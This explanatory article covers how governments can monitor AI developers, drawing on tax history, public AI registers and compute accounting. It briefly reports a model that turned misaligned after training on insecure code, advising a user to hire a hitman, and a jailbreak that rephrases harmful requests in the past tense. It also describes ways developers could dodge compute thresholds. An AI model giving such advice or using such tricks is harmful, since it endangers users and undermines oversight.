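# State capacity to monitor and audit AI systems and their training data

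## What does a government need before it can oversee an activity?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, such as collecting a tax, enforcing a building code or running a vaccination campaign. Two countries can pass the same law and get very different results, and political scientists and economists use the term to describe that difference. Governments have begun to pass laws about artificial intelligence (AI). A parliament can order the companies that train AI models to report dangerous failures or to respect copyright in their training material, but the order has little effect unless officials can find out who is training models, on what material, and what happened afterwards.

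### Information capacity and legibility

The ability to find things out is a distinct part of state capacity, which researchers call information capacity. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) defines it as a state's ability to gather and analyse reliable information about its population and territory. Its usual tools are the census, the land register and the statistics office. It differs from fiscal capacity, which is the ability to raise revenue, and from the ability to enforce rules, and a state can be strong in one and weak in another. Many premodern rulers raised revenue while knowing little about their taxpayers, because they left collection to private contractors called tax farmers. A modern state with an excellent census may still lack the inspectors to use it.

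Good records are also useful beyond their original purpose. Vom Hau and colleagues point out that once an office has recorded who lives where and who owns what, other offices can use the files to plan public health measures, conscript soldiers or assess taxes. Clerks who have learned to run a census can also run other surveys.

Some activities are much easier to record than others. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for how far people, property or activity appear in standard forms that officials at a distance can read and compare. The book is largely a warning about what states did with these simplified pictures, but it is also a history of how officials came to have them.

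Legibility depends on the reader. Scott's later essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), describes a small road between the towns of Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names don't confuse local people, but they would confuse an ambulance dispatcher. On state maps, the road is Route 77.

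Land maps also serve outsiders. In the Russian villages that Scott describes, a household might farm ten to fifteen separate strips, spread out so that every family had some of each kind of land, and the village moved the boundary stakes from time to time as families grew or shrank. The villagers found this simple, but the tsar's officials had little idea who cultivated what. When the government requisitioned grain and animals during the First World War, it ruined some farmers while others managed to hoard. A cadastral map solves the officials' problem by showing little more than each parcel's boundaries and owner. It works only if all surveyors use the same methods. The survey for a Dutch land tax in 1807 required them to use the same measurements and map scale, 1:2,880, and provided for periodic inspection of their instruments.

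Surnames helped governments keep track of people, as maps helped them keep track of land. In medieval England, a tax collector might find that nine men in ten shared six first names, and clerks who needed a second name to tell them apart sometimes invented one. When Florence tried in 1427 to list its subjects with their wealth, landholdings and ages, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott treats these differences as a rough measure of state capacity. The census failed. Ordinary people resisted it, many local elites did not comply, the work was slow and expensive, and officials went back to the old system.

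### Five conditions for oversight

These cases suggest that a government can oversee an activity only if the activity leaves a record in a standard form, so that officials can compare cases. The government also needs the right to obtain that record. Someone must be able to check it against independent evidence, and someone must be able to act on the result by ordering a repair, imposing a fine or stopping the activity.

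Car regulation shows how registration, identification and inspection fit together. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield notes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that American owners must register their cars with a department of motor vehicles. Every car also has a unique vehicle identification number, and in many places the owner must bring the car in for periodic inspections, which can reveal faults such as worn brakes.

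- If the car has no number, an inspector may find the fault, but nobody can connect it with the same car at another garage next month.
- If every dealer invents its own numbers, two cars may share one, and a search of the register brings up the wrong owner. This is the Durham Road again.
- If garages keep the results to themselves and no law lets the department ask for them, the department knows that the car exists and nothing about its brakes.
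- If owners may certify their own brakes, the file is complete, tidy and available, and it may be false.
- If the inspector fails the car but nobody can suspend its registration or take it off the road, the car drives on with bad brakes and an accurate file.

Strength at one step does not make up for a gap at another. A department with worthless inspections gains nothing from a better database. But a register is cheaper and more visible than a corps of inspectors, so a government that has set one up can feel that it has dealt with the problem.

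Governments have trouble getting complete and comparable records even of the AI they use themselves. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, cite a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three reported a compulsory central list of uses, and another ten had voluntary lists. Das and Guha then collected 8,368 records from 17 public registers and inventories, covering 72 countries, and sorted their contents into 23 comparable fields. They had to decide, for example, that "human review required" on one form meant roughly the same thing as "human intervention" on another. Most registers described the system itself, but few covered its risks, its legal basis, outside evaluation or how a citizen could appeal.

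The study distinguishes two gaps that look identical to someone searching a register: either the form had no field for the information, or the agency left the field blank. A government can fix the first by rewriting the form and the second by pressing the agency to answer. Longer forms were not reliably filled in more completely. Where two registers covered the same country, they overlapped only in part, so a system's absence from a list is weak evidence that nobody is using it. The study covers only public lists, and officials may know more than they publish. Still, these governments were recording their own conduct, so a regulated company's trade secrets were not an obstacle.

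A government must also act on information in time. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the United Nations' scientific panel on AI identified this as a central difficulty for governments, which need evidence to govern AI well but may find that it becomes clear too late to use.

### Monitoring, audit and disclosure

Monitoring is the continuing or repeated collection of information about an activity, such as a camera count of cars on a motorway or a monthly return of a data centre's electricity use. An audit checks particular claims or conduct against a stated standard, using evidence that the audited party does not fully control. The brake inspection is an audit because the inspector measures the brakes instead of asking about them. Monitoring can go on for years without anyone checking whether the figures are true, and an audit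 that establishes the facts on one day can miss what happens afterwards.

In Hadfield's example, an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can send it test messages through an API, the connection that other software uses to reach the model. The auditor learns how the chatbot responds to those messages, but not how often real users send similar ones or how much of the good behaviour comes from a filter that the company could remove. The company may also change the model after the test, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

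In disclosure, the regulated party itself hands over information. It may go to the public, where journalists, researchers, customers and rivals can read it, or to the government alone. Hadfield compares confidential disclosure with tax, where the authorities see commercial details that a business need not publish. A confidential disclosure can be more detailed than a public one, because a company can reasonably tell an official more than it would tell its competitors. But it also has far fewer readers, and it achieves very little if nobody in the office that receives it understands it. In both cases, the information remains the company's own account until someone checks it.

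Terminology varies across the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" for whether people can understand how an AI agent reached its decisions, and "auditability" for whether they can reconstruct what the agent did. An agent could be legible in this sense even if the government did not know it existed.

### How developers make a model

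A general-purpose AI model is one that people can use for many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images. It consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process that produces them into stages, which overlap in practice.

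The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, first has staff and contractors gather text, images and audio from the internet and elsewhere, remove duplicates and some harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a computer can process. The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations involved, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

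Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to respond in a particular way. In post-training, the developer trains it further on narrower material, some of it machine-generated, and rewards the answers it wants. Developers alternate between training and testing throughout this stage until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other functions.

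Building a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. If it releases the model, it may offer access through an app or an API while keeping the weights private, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers continue to update models after release, so the version people use in December may differ from the one tested in June.

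All of these activities leave evidence, but different parties hold it. A large training run needs chips, buildings and electricity, and the companies that sell or rent them know something about the buyer. The developer keeps the dataset and test results on its own computers, where outsiders can see little of what they contain. Use inside the company leaves the least evidence for outsiders to find, because no customers are involved who might notice something.

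### Why general-purpose models are harder to read than earlier AI

Hadfield argues that before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, existing arrangements gave governments enough visibility into AI. A typical system did one job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones or sorting loan applicants. An identifiable business put it into an identifiable product, so the regulator of banks or medical devices knew where to look. The European Union's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, likewise regulated AI by its uses. Hadfield gives three reasons why general-purpose models do not fit this approach.

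The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, and the evidence of how they use it is scattered among the businesses that build on it. Some scholars regard AI as a normal technology that existing regulators can handle by watching its applications. Hadfield disagrees, noting that governments regulate electricity itself as well as the appliances that run on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every product that depends on it, which also supports overseeing models directly. The electricity analogy is limited, though, because engineers can define a safe electrical supply and measure whether a grid provides it. According to the same report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a general-purpose model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

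Hadfield's next reason is that nobody understands well how these models work. When an aircraft's autopilot fails, investigators can trace the failure to code that a person wrote. They can't trace a model's failure this way because its weights come from an automatic process. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on examples of insecure computer code. It learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give advice such as hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse. An inspector who read the training examples would have had no obvious reason to predict this. Testing a model from the outside can also miss problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions research in which people got past a model's safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

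The remaining reason is secrecy. Private companies build the most advanced ("frontier") models under the protection of trade secret law and confidentiality agreements, and even those that publish a model's weights often keep its data and methods secret. Other industries have secrets too, but a regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and examine it using public science, and inventors who wanted a patent had to publish how the invention worked. Frontier models cost too much for a university to reproduce, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, including security and the protection of their intellectual property, but it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

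Secrecy and poor understanding call for different remedies. A legislature can override secrecy by requiring companies to hand over information, and Hadfield proposes compulsory registration of frontier models for that purpose. Legislation is less able to fix poor understanding, because a company cannot disclose an explanation it does not have.

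## What does the history of taxation show about records and enforcement?

Tax offices have centuries of experience making people hand over information they would rather keep private. Their records also let researchers compare what people declared with what they owed, and measure how both changed when officials began to check. Much of the best evidence on whether records change what a state can enforce therefore comes from taxation.

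### Measuring legibility from mistakes about age

The political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2013), in *The Art of Counting the Governed*, judge the quality of a government's records by the mistakes people make about their ages, since the government's own opinion is a poor guide. They argue that people learn their exact age when they need it to deal with the state, such as when enrolling in school, voting or claiming a benefit. Birth certificates and identity cards then help them keep track of it. In Soviet Central Asia in the 1920s, a woman's exact age became important when the authorities required couples to register their marriages with proof of age. Many men avoided Soviet offices altogether, not even reporting births there, and kept using a mullah.

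People who are unsure of their age often give a round number, a pattern demographers call age heaping. If a census records 1,000 people who all know their age, roughly 100 ages should end in each digit from 0 to 9. If instead 190 ages end in 0, 170 end in 5, and 80 end in each of the other digits, then 0 and 5 have 160 people too many, so at least 160 people gave a wrong age. The Myers index, which Lee and Zhang used in a 2017 article, works in roughly this way, but adjusts for a population having fewer people at older ages. Argentina's score fell from 23.71 on its 1869 census to 17.78 on its 1895 census, which means that heaping declined.

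Age heaping is an indirect measure. Rosenzweig, in *Age is measured with systematic measurement error in developing country surveys*, found more heaping than chance would explain, and it varied with personal characteristics that could affect whether someone was able or willing to give an accurate age. People may also learn to handle numbers by trading in a market, without the state's help. Lee and Zhang accounted for this in their checks by first removing the part of each country's score that its income per head could predict.

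The 2013 paper, which covered more than 75 countries, found that civil wars were less likely to break out where recorded ages were more accurate, even after accounting for economic conditions. The 2017 article extended the data to more than 120 countries and linked accurate age records to higher taxation and better public services.

Vom Hau and colleagues then used the same scores to look more closely at taxes between 1980 and 2010, controlling for countries' income, democracy, population density and rough terrain. A country whose legibility was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) collected 3.1 percentage points more of its national income in tax. About one point came from direct taxes, such as those on profits and land, and two from indirect taxes, such as those on sales and imports. Legibility had no clear link with revenue from natural resources, which would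 be expected if a government can tax a mine without knowing much about its citizens. It also had no clear link with personal income tax once the controls were included, which is more surprising because few taxes require more knowledge of individuals. Vom Hau and colleagues suggest that this tax raises too little in poorer countries to show a pattern.

The results generally held up with other measures. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2019) provides one of them, an index for 85 states based on their censuses, yearbooks, population registers and statistics offices. These are still correlations, and a well-run government may simply be good at both taking censuses and collecting taxes.

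### Which came first in Chile and Argentina

History offers some evidence about cause and effect because it shows the order of events. In 1834, Chile's finance minister partly blamed the poor state of government revenue on arbitrary tax collection, which he attributed to a lack of proper data. In 1840, the country's only internal taxes were monopoly charges on tobacco, playing cards and salt. Its first land register, from the 1830s, covered about 12,000 properties, all rural.

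The government opened a statistics office in the 1840s, and officials later assessed more than 43,000 properties for tax. In 1874, they completed a land map that included urban property for the first time. Taxes on urban property and inheritance followed in 1878, and an income tax in 1879. According to vom Hau and colleagues, revenue from internal taxes grew almost fortyfold between 1840 and 1875, though customs duties still brought in more.

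Chile's export booms or its victories in two wars could also have strengthened its tax offices in this period. But the government could hardly have taxed urban property by value without a list of urban properties. It also didn't need a rich treasury to start keeping such lists. Argentina's national statistics office, founded in 1864, had five employees and accounted for 0.4% of the interior ministry's spending. Over the following decades, Argentina's tax revenue rose from 2% of national income to 7%.

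Argentine officials also learned not to trust all the figures they had. When the finance ministry studied the effect of alcohol taxes in 1897, it had production data going back to 1891, but it used only the data from 1895 onwards because a new office had begun controlling their quality that year.

In both countries, the people with the most to lose from taxation also decided how good the records would be. Chilean landowners had feared that better statistics would bring higher taxes. By the late 1860s, many believed that figures on farm output would steady prices and help them plan, and their association pressed officials to collect more. Argentine manufacturers were slower to cooperate. They wanted protective tariffs, while the country's leading statisticians favoured free trade. When the statistics office asked two industrial associations for help in 1885, only one agreed. Manufacturers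 helped to plan the 1895 census, which counted factories accurately but recorded their output and capital badly. Census-takers can find factories themselves, but they usually have to rely on owners to report what the factories produce.

A government can also have information and not use it. Chile abolished its new direct taxes soon afterwards, when nitrate exports brought in revenue that was easier to collect.

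### When hiding income pays

Records change a taxpayer's behaviour only if they change what the taxpayer expects to happen if they lie. Economists usually start from a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. In a simple version, the taxpayer is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Let T be the tax due on some income that the taxpayer could hide, p the chance that the authorities detect and punish the evasion, and s the penalty as a multiple of the tax.

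If nobody catches the taxpayer, the gain is T. If somebody does, the taxpayer pays the tax after all, plus a penalty of sT. The expected gain from hiding the income is therefore

(1 − p)T − psT = T[1 − p(1 + s)]

Hiding pays whenever p(1 + s) is below 1.

If a taxpayer owes $1,000 and the penalty for evasion equals the tax, s is 1. When the chance of detection, p, is 2%, p(1 + s) is 0.04. A taxpayer who evades then has a 98% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000, so the expected gain is $960. When p is 90%, p(1 + s) is 1.8 and the expected loss is $800. The expected gain falls to zero when p reaches 50%. A government that could not raise p above 2% would need a penalty of 49 times the tax to bring the expected gain to zero.

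In countries such as Denmark, most people pay nearly all the tax they owe, even though tax authorities audit only a small share of returns. With so few audits, the rule seems to predict that nearly everyone will cheat. Either these taxpayers are more honest than the model assumes, or their chance of being caught is much higher than the audit rate suggests.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested these explanations with the Danish tax authority, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

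The auditors found almost no evasion on income that someone else, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the government. On income that only the taxpayer reported, such as earnings from self-employment, people hid more than a third. Overall evasion was low because third parties report most Danish income. The threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

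The evasion rule explains this pattern well. A computer can compare the salary on a return with the employer's report, so p may be close to 90% even if no inspector ever visits. For a cash job, p is closer to the audit rate. Honesty alone can't easily explain the pattern, because the same person may declare every krone of a salary and leave out a cash job. The real difference in evasion between the two kinds of income is probably larger than the audits found, since an auditor may find no trace of a cash payment.

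### Why a buyer's receipt is credible

A third party's report is useful only if the third party has reason to report accurately. Value added tax (VAT) creates such a reason. A business charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT on its purchases, so it pays tax only on the difference.

Chile's value-added tax rate is 19%. If a sawmill sells $100 of timber to a furniture maker, the sale adds $19 to the sawmill's tax bill and takes $19 off the furniture maker's. The sawmill would benefit from hiding the sale, but the furniture maker needs a receipt to claim the deduction. If both leave the sale off their books, the sawmill gains $19 and the furniture maker loses $19, so they have no profit to share. If only the sawmill leaves it out, an inspector can detect the omission by comparing the two sets of books.

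The arrangement fails at the end of the chain, because someone who buys a table for their kitchen has no VAT to deduct and no need for a receipt. The shop can therefore omit the sale without anyone's help. Collusion can spread back up the chain from there. A shop that hides some of its sales has less use for deductions and may agree to buy part of its stock off the books. Its supplier can then hide those sales, and may buy some of its own materials in the same way.

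Collusion is harder for large organisations. According to a review by VoxDev, a website on development economics, a firm could in principle agree with its staff and trading partners to under-report its business, but the agreement becomes harder to sustain as more people know about it, because any one of them can report the firm.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) tested the VAT mechanism in two experiments with Chile's tax authority. In the first, the authority sent a letter to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, telling them that they had been selected for analysis and might be audited if irregularities were found. Another 306,605 firms received no letter. There were two further groups of about 18,500 firms each. One received an appeal to civic duty, and the other received a notice about the tax authority's website.

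The median firm that received the audit warning soon declared about 12% more VAT than the median firm that received no letter. The difference then shrank and was gone after about 15 months. The other two letters had no marked effect, so neither civic feeling nor the mere arrival of official mail explains the result. Everything in the warning was true, but the authority had not increased its audits. Pomeranz cautions that an authority could lose credibility if it kept sending such letters without following up with real audits.

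The main test compared the warning's effect on reported sales to consumers and to other businesses. The effect was larger for consumer sales, even though receipts make evasion on business sales easier for an audit to find. Among firms that made both kinds of sale, the warning raised the share reporting higher consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other businesses, the change was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pomeranz concludes that firms were already reporting their business sales fairly honestly, because they knew that the buyer had a record. Business and consumer sales differ in other ways too, so this inference needed a second test.

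That test involved 5,600 very small firms, mostly rural, whose returns looked suspicious. Many had reported sales below their costs month after month without going out of business. The authority warned a random half of them of a coming audit and later set out to audit them all. Because of an earthquake and administrative delays, it audited only about 27%, but it identified 2,829 trading partners from their books.

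Among the warned firms' suppliers, the share declaring more VAT than a year earlier rose by about 4.3 percentage points, while the firms' customers showed no significant change. This fits the way VAT works, because a firm that expects an audit insists on proper receipts for its purchases, so its suppliers have to declare those sales. If the warnings had only started a rumour about inspections, customers should have declared more too.

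Both results matter for the design of reporting rules. Most Chilean firms kept their records in handwritten books that officials could see only during an audit, yet the possibility that officials would compare them was enough to influence what most firms declared. The suspicious rural firms were subject to the same VAT rules, but the paper trail did little to restrain them until they received the audit warning, probably because they had judged, correctly, that nobody was likely to check.

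### What firms did when Ecuador checked one number

Ecuador is a test of what happens when a government has good third-party information but little power to act on it. From 2007, its tax authority collected digital lists of what firms bought and from whom. Officials could calculate a company's minimum sales by adding up the purchases other firms reported making from it. Before 2011, they compared this figure with the company's own reported sales only in special cases.

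*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that 24% of company tax returns declared less revenue than other sources had reported. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority wrote to almost 8,000 firms about such gaps and asked them to correct old returns. More than half of the gaps exceeded $50,000, and 28% of the firms had originally declared no revenue at all.

Only 10–20% of the firms filed a correction. Some never received the message, but most ignored it, and legal obstacles made it hard for the authority to prosecute them. In the evasion rule, p is the chance of being both detected and punished. The firms that ignored the message knew that officials had detected the gap, but still thought it safe not to respond.

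The firms that did respond were careful about how much they admitted. The first round of letters stated only that a gap existed, and firms that raised their reported revenue did so by 36 cents for each dollar of the gap. Later letters gave the authority's own figure. Firms then raised their reported revenue by 93 cents per dollar of the gap, and 36% of those that filed corrections matched the authority's figure exactly. Inspectors who reveal what they already know may therefore learn little more.

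The corrections brought in hardly any tax, because the firms declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue. A sample letter gives a company's declared revenue as $190,500 and the official figure as $255,300, a gap of $64,800. If a company accepted that figure and followed the average pattern, it would add about $62,200 in costs, and its taxable profit would rise by only about $2,600.

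Third-party information could not prevent companies from overstating their costs, because suppliers' reports can prove that a company spent at least a certain amount, but not that it spent nothing more. Companies also tended to claim costs that were hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs".

Some of the added costs may have been genuine, since many firms seem to have hidden both revenue and costs from the start. They seem to have done so because auditors looked for unusually low profits relative to sales, and a company that underreports both figures looks small but normal. Even so, the government had corrected reported revenue without collecting much more tax. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that third-party reporting alone is unlikely to improve tax collection in low-income countries, though it could become more useful as it covers more transactions and officials get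 better at checking the rest.

### How people keep a state partly blind

The Ecuadorian firms adjusted their figures individually, but landowners have sometimes weakened a whole system of records, in some cases by taking part in it.

*One-Eyed State* (Sánchez-Talanquer, 2020) examines two attempts at land reform by Colombia's Liberal Party. Registrations rose sharply in Conservative municipalities where landholders felt threatened by the reforms, because an official entry helped them defend their claims if ownership was disputed. Tax revenue there lagged behind because landholders used their influence to keep official valuations low. The state learned who owned the land but not what it was worth, so the number of registered properties alone would have overstated the growth in its capacity.

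Even an accurate register may do little for the central government. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the detailed land register that Napoleon ordered for France. It argues that when politics is unstable, the revenue benefits of legibility may remain local.

Officials can distort records as well. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* (2024) distinguishes what a census system can collect from how the results change as officials report them up the hierarchy. Sometimes governments improve their records but do little with them. Phillips, in *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*, compared government databases of schools and health clinics and found that little changed when a school or clinic became legible to the state.

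### What carries over to AI

The evasion rule applies to any duty to report, but an AI developer that conceals something usually stands to gain more than a tax saving. It may avoid a lawsuit or gain a few months on a rival. Suppose a developer that is caught loses this gain (G) and pays a fine (F). Concealment is then profitable on average when p(1 + F/G) is below 1, where p is the chance of detection. If the gain were $100 million and the fine $10 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 91% to deter the developer. A regulator may also find G hard to estimate, whereas a tax inspector can calculate the tax due once the income is known.

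The small number of leading developers should make it easier to raise the probability of an audit. Chile's tax authority oversaw more than 400,000 firms and could visit only a fraction of them, while an agency that supervised a dozen developers could examine every one each year. But inspectors would have less to compare. Chilean officials found suspicious firms by comparing them with others in the same line of business, and a dozen developers with different methods don't provide a norm for that kind of comparison. A company that deals with only a few large suppliers can also keep a secret more easily than one that deals with hundreds.

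Third parties such as chip makers and cloud firms also hold records of what developers buy, but they have no equivalent of the furniture maker's $19. Unless the law penalises false reports, they may gain more from pleasing a large customer than from reporting accurately. Copyright owners have interests opposed to the developer's. A publisher that licensed its books to a developer has a contract as evidence, but a writer whose website the developer copied without asking has no such record, though their motive to complain may be equally strong.

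Governments have sometimes learned about an activity by tracking the materials it needs. In colonial Mexico, a new way of refining silver required mercury, which the Spanish Crown controlled, so officials could estimate each district's silver production much better than before. Sellars and Garfias found in *Fiscal Legibility and State Development* that mining districts then moved more quickly than others from rule through local intermediaries to direct rule. The estimates depended on a fairly stable relation between mercury and silver. The relation between computing power and what AI developers produce with it is less stable, because they keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

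Tax inspectors also have money as a common unit. The sawmill's sale and the furniture maker's purchase should be the same number, and any difference needs an explanation. AI has no settled unit of this kind. Training data can be counted in documents, words or bytes, and each count falls when duplicates are removed, so a developer's figures and a supplier's could disagree even though neither company has lied. Training compute comes closest to a standard measure, but two models trained with the same amount may differ in what they can do.

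AI developers could easily respond as the Ecuadorian taxpayers did. If a law requires them to itemise licensed books but lets them put everything else under "other sources", they can use that heading the way the taxpayers used "Other Administrative Costs". A regulator would have to be able to examine the material under "other sources" as well as the list of licensed books.

Tax authorities also have more time than AI regulators. Ecuador sent its first letters to firms in 2011, about their 2008 returns, and the delay did not change what the firms had earned or owed. Three years after a complaint about an AI model, the developer may have changed the model many times or withdrawn it, and an order to correct it would come too late for the people the model had already harmed.

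## What can chips, data centres and computing power reveal?

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to count. Anyone with access can copy a dataset, and engineers can take new training methods with them when they change jobs, but the chips that train a large model are physical objects. Few firms can make them, they fill large buildings, and somebody pays for them and their electricity. Companies other than the developer therefore hold much of the evidence.

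Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments use this evidence to check on large training runs. In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues made the broader case for overseeing AI through computing power (compute), arguing that it is detectable and quantifiable, that suppliers can withhold it, and that only a few companies produce it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body, has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

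### Who already holds records

Several kinds of organisation keep relevant records for their own purposes.

| Record holder | What the records show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | How many chips of each type they sold, and to whom | Where the chips went after the first buyer |
| Customs authorities | The declared type, number, value and importer of goods | False declarations, and what happened after import |
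| Cloud firms | Which customer rented how many chips, and for how long | Who is behind the customer, and often what the chips computed |
| Electricity utilities | How much power a site uses | Which chips are there and who is using them |

None of these records is enough alone. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a cluster of 10,000 chips draws 14 megawatts. A utility could not easily distinguish that cluster from a data centre that streams films. Belfield describes a possible training run in 2030 that would need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. A utility would notice that, but it wouldn't know what the chips were doing.

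A government can require companies to bring some of this information together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, did so in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A company that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China must report how many it has shipped to American customers, explain how the buyer will screen its own customers, and list any remote users based in China, Russia or six other places. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of the chips before export. BIS has to check the list of remote users itself.

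### How to estimate the size of a training run

Engineers can estimate the compute for a main training run from two numbers:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, essentially the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

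For models with 100 billion and 200 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, the results are:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first model falls just below the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the second is above it. For comparison, Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

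Dividing the number of operations by a chip's speed gives the chip time needed for training, from which the cost can be estimated. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the smaller model needs 2.25 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 6.25 million chip-hours. That would occupy 10,000 chips for 26 days and, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, cost $12.5 million.

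A regulator can use the two calculations to check each other. Suppose the developer reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the cloud firm billed it for 12.5 million chip-hours. The developer may have trained a larger model than its report implies, or trained the smaller one inefficiently, with chips running at 20% of peak speed. The regulator can't tell which from the bill alone, but the mismatch is a reason to ask for the engineering logs.

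N in the formula should include only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is a fraction of the total. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew the total but not the number used per token would overestimate the compute twentyfold.

### The case for a threshold

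Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start. Belfield objects to regulating models by their abilities, though this would be more direct, because developers often discover those abilities only after training or even after release. Until recently, governments learned about a new leading model when the company announced it, unless the company chose to notify them earlier.

A compute threshold also spares most developers any extra work. Belfield expected regulators to deal with only five to ten companies, each carrying out one or two frontier training runs a year. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which brings additional legal duties. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

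Developers can keep a training run secret by not reporting it, so Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres also receive regular, anonymised usage reports. In one version, which Belfield credits to Shavit, the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

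### Where a threshold can fail

The most familiar difficulty is that training keeps getting more efficient. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

Those estimates imply very different computing needs. On the assumptions above, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. After two years of threefold annual improvements, a developer could match the result with about 770,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for a month. After two years of sixtyfold annual improvements, it would need about 1,900 chip-hours, or ten days on a single server with eight chips. A cloud firm would notice the larger order, but the smaller one would look like thousands of others.

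A fixed compute threshold can also become too low. As training budgets grow, more models cross it, including some that are far from the frontier. A regulator can raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but it then becomes more likely to miss an efficient model. Lowering the threshold would give it many more companies to deal with.

The 6ND estimate covers only the main training run. If the developer of the smaller model used another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for post-training, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold. The AI Act counts cumulative training compute, so the regulator can address this by requiring complete records.

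Compute used to run a model is harder to fit into a threshold. Many models give better answers if they first work through a problem at length, and each token they generate takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁷ to generate a million. Its training compute is the same in both cases, though it may solve a much harder problem with the million tokens. Barnett suggests that if dangerous abilities required a lot of this extra compute, only large clusters could provide it, and governments might already be monitoring those.

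A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of those outputs takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. The new model benefits from the compute used to train the stronger one, but that compute appears in another company's records. That company might notice a customer requesting a trillion tokens, but it would be less likely to notice if the customer spread the requests across hundreds of accounts. It would have no record of the requests if the customer had downloaded the model and run it privately.

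Finally, a developer could spread training over several sites, each too small to attract attention. This is difficult because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model. Barnett discusses limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, and asking internet providers to look for the exchanges, though a competent developer might disguise them. A regulator that knows the sites are connected can count them as one.

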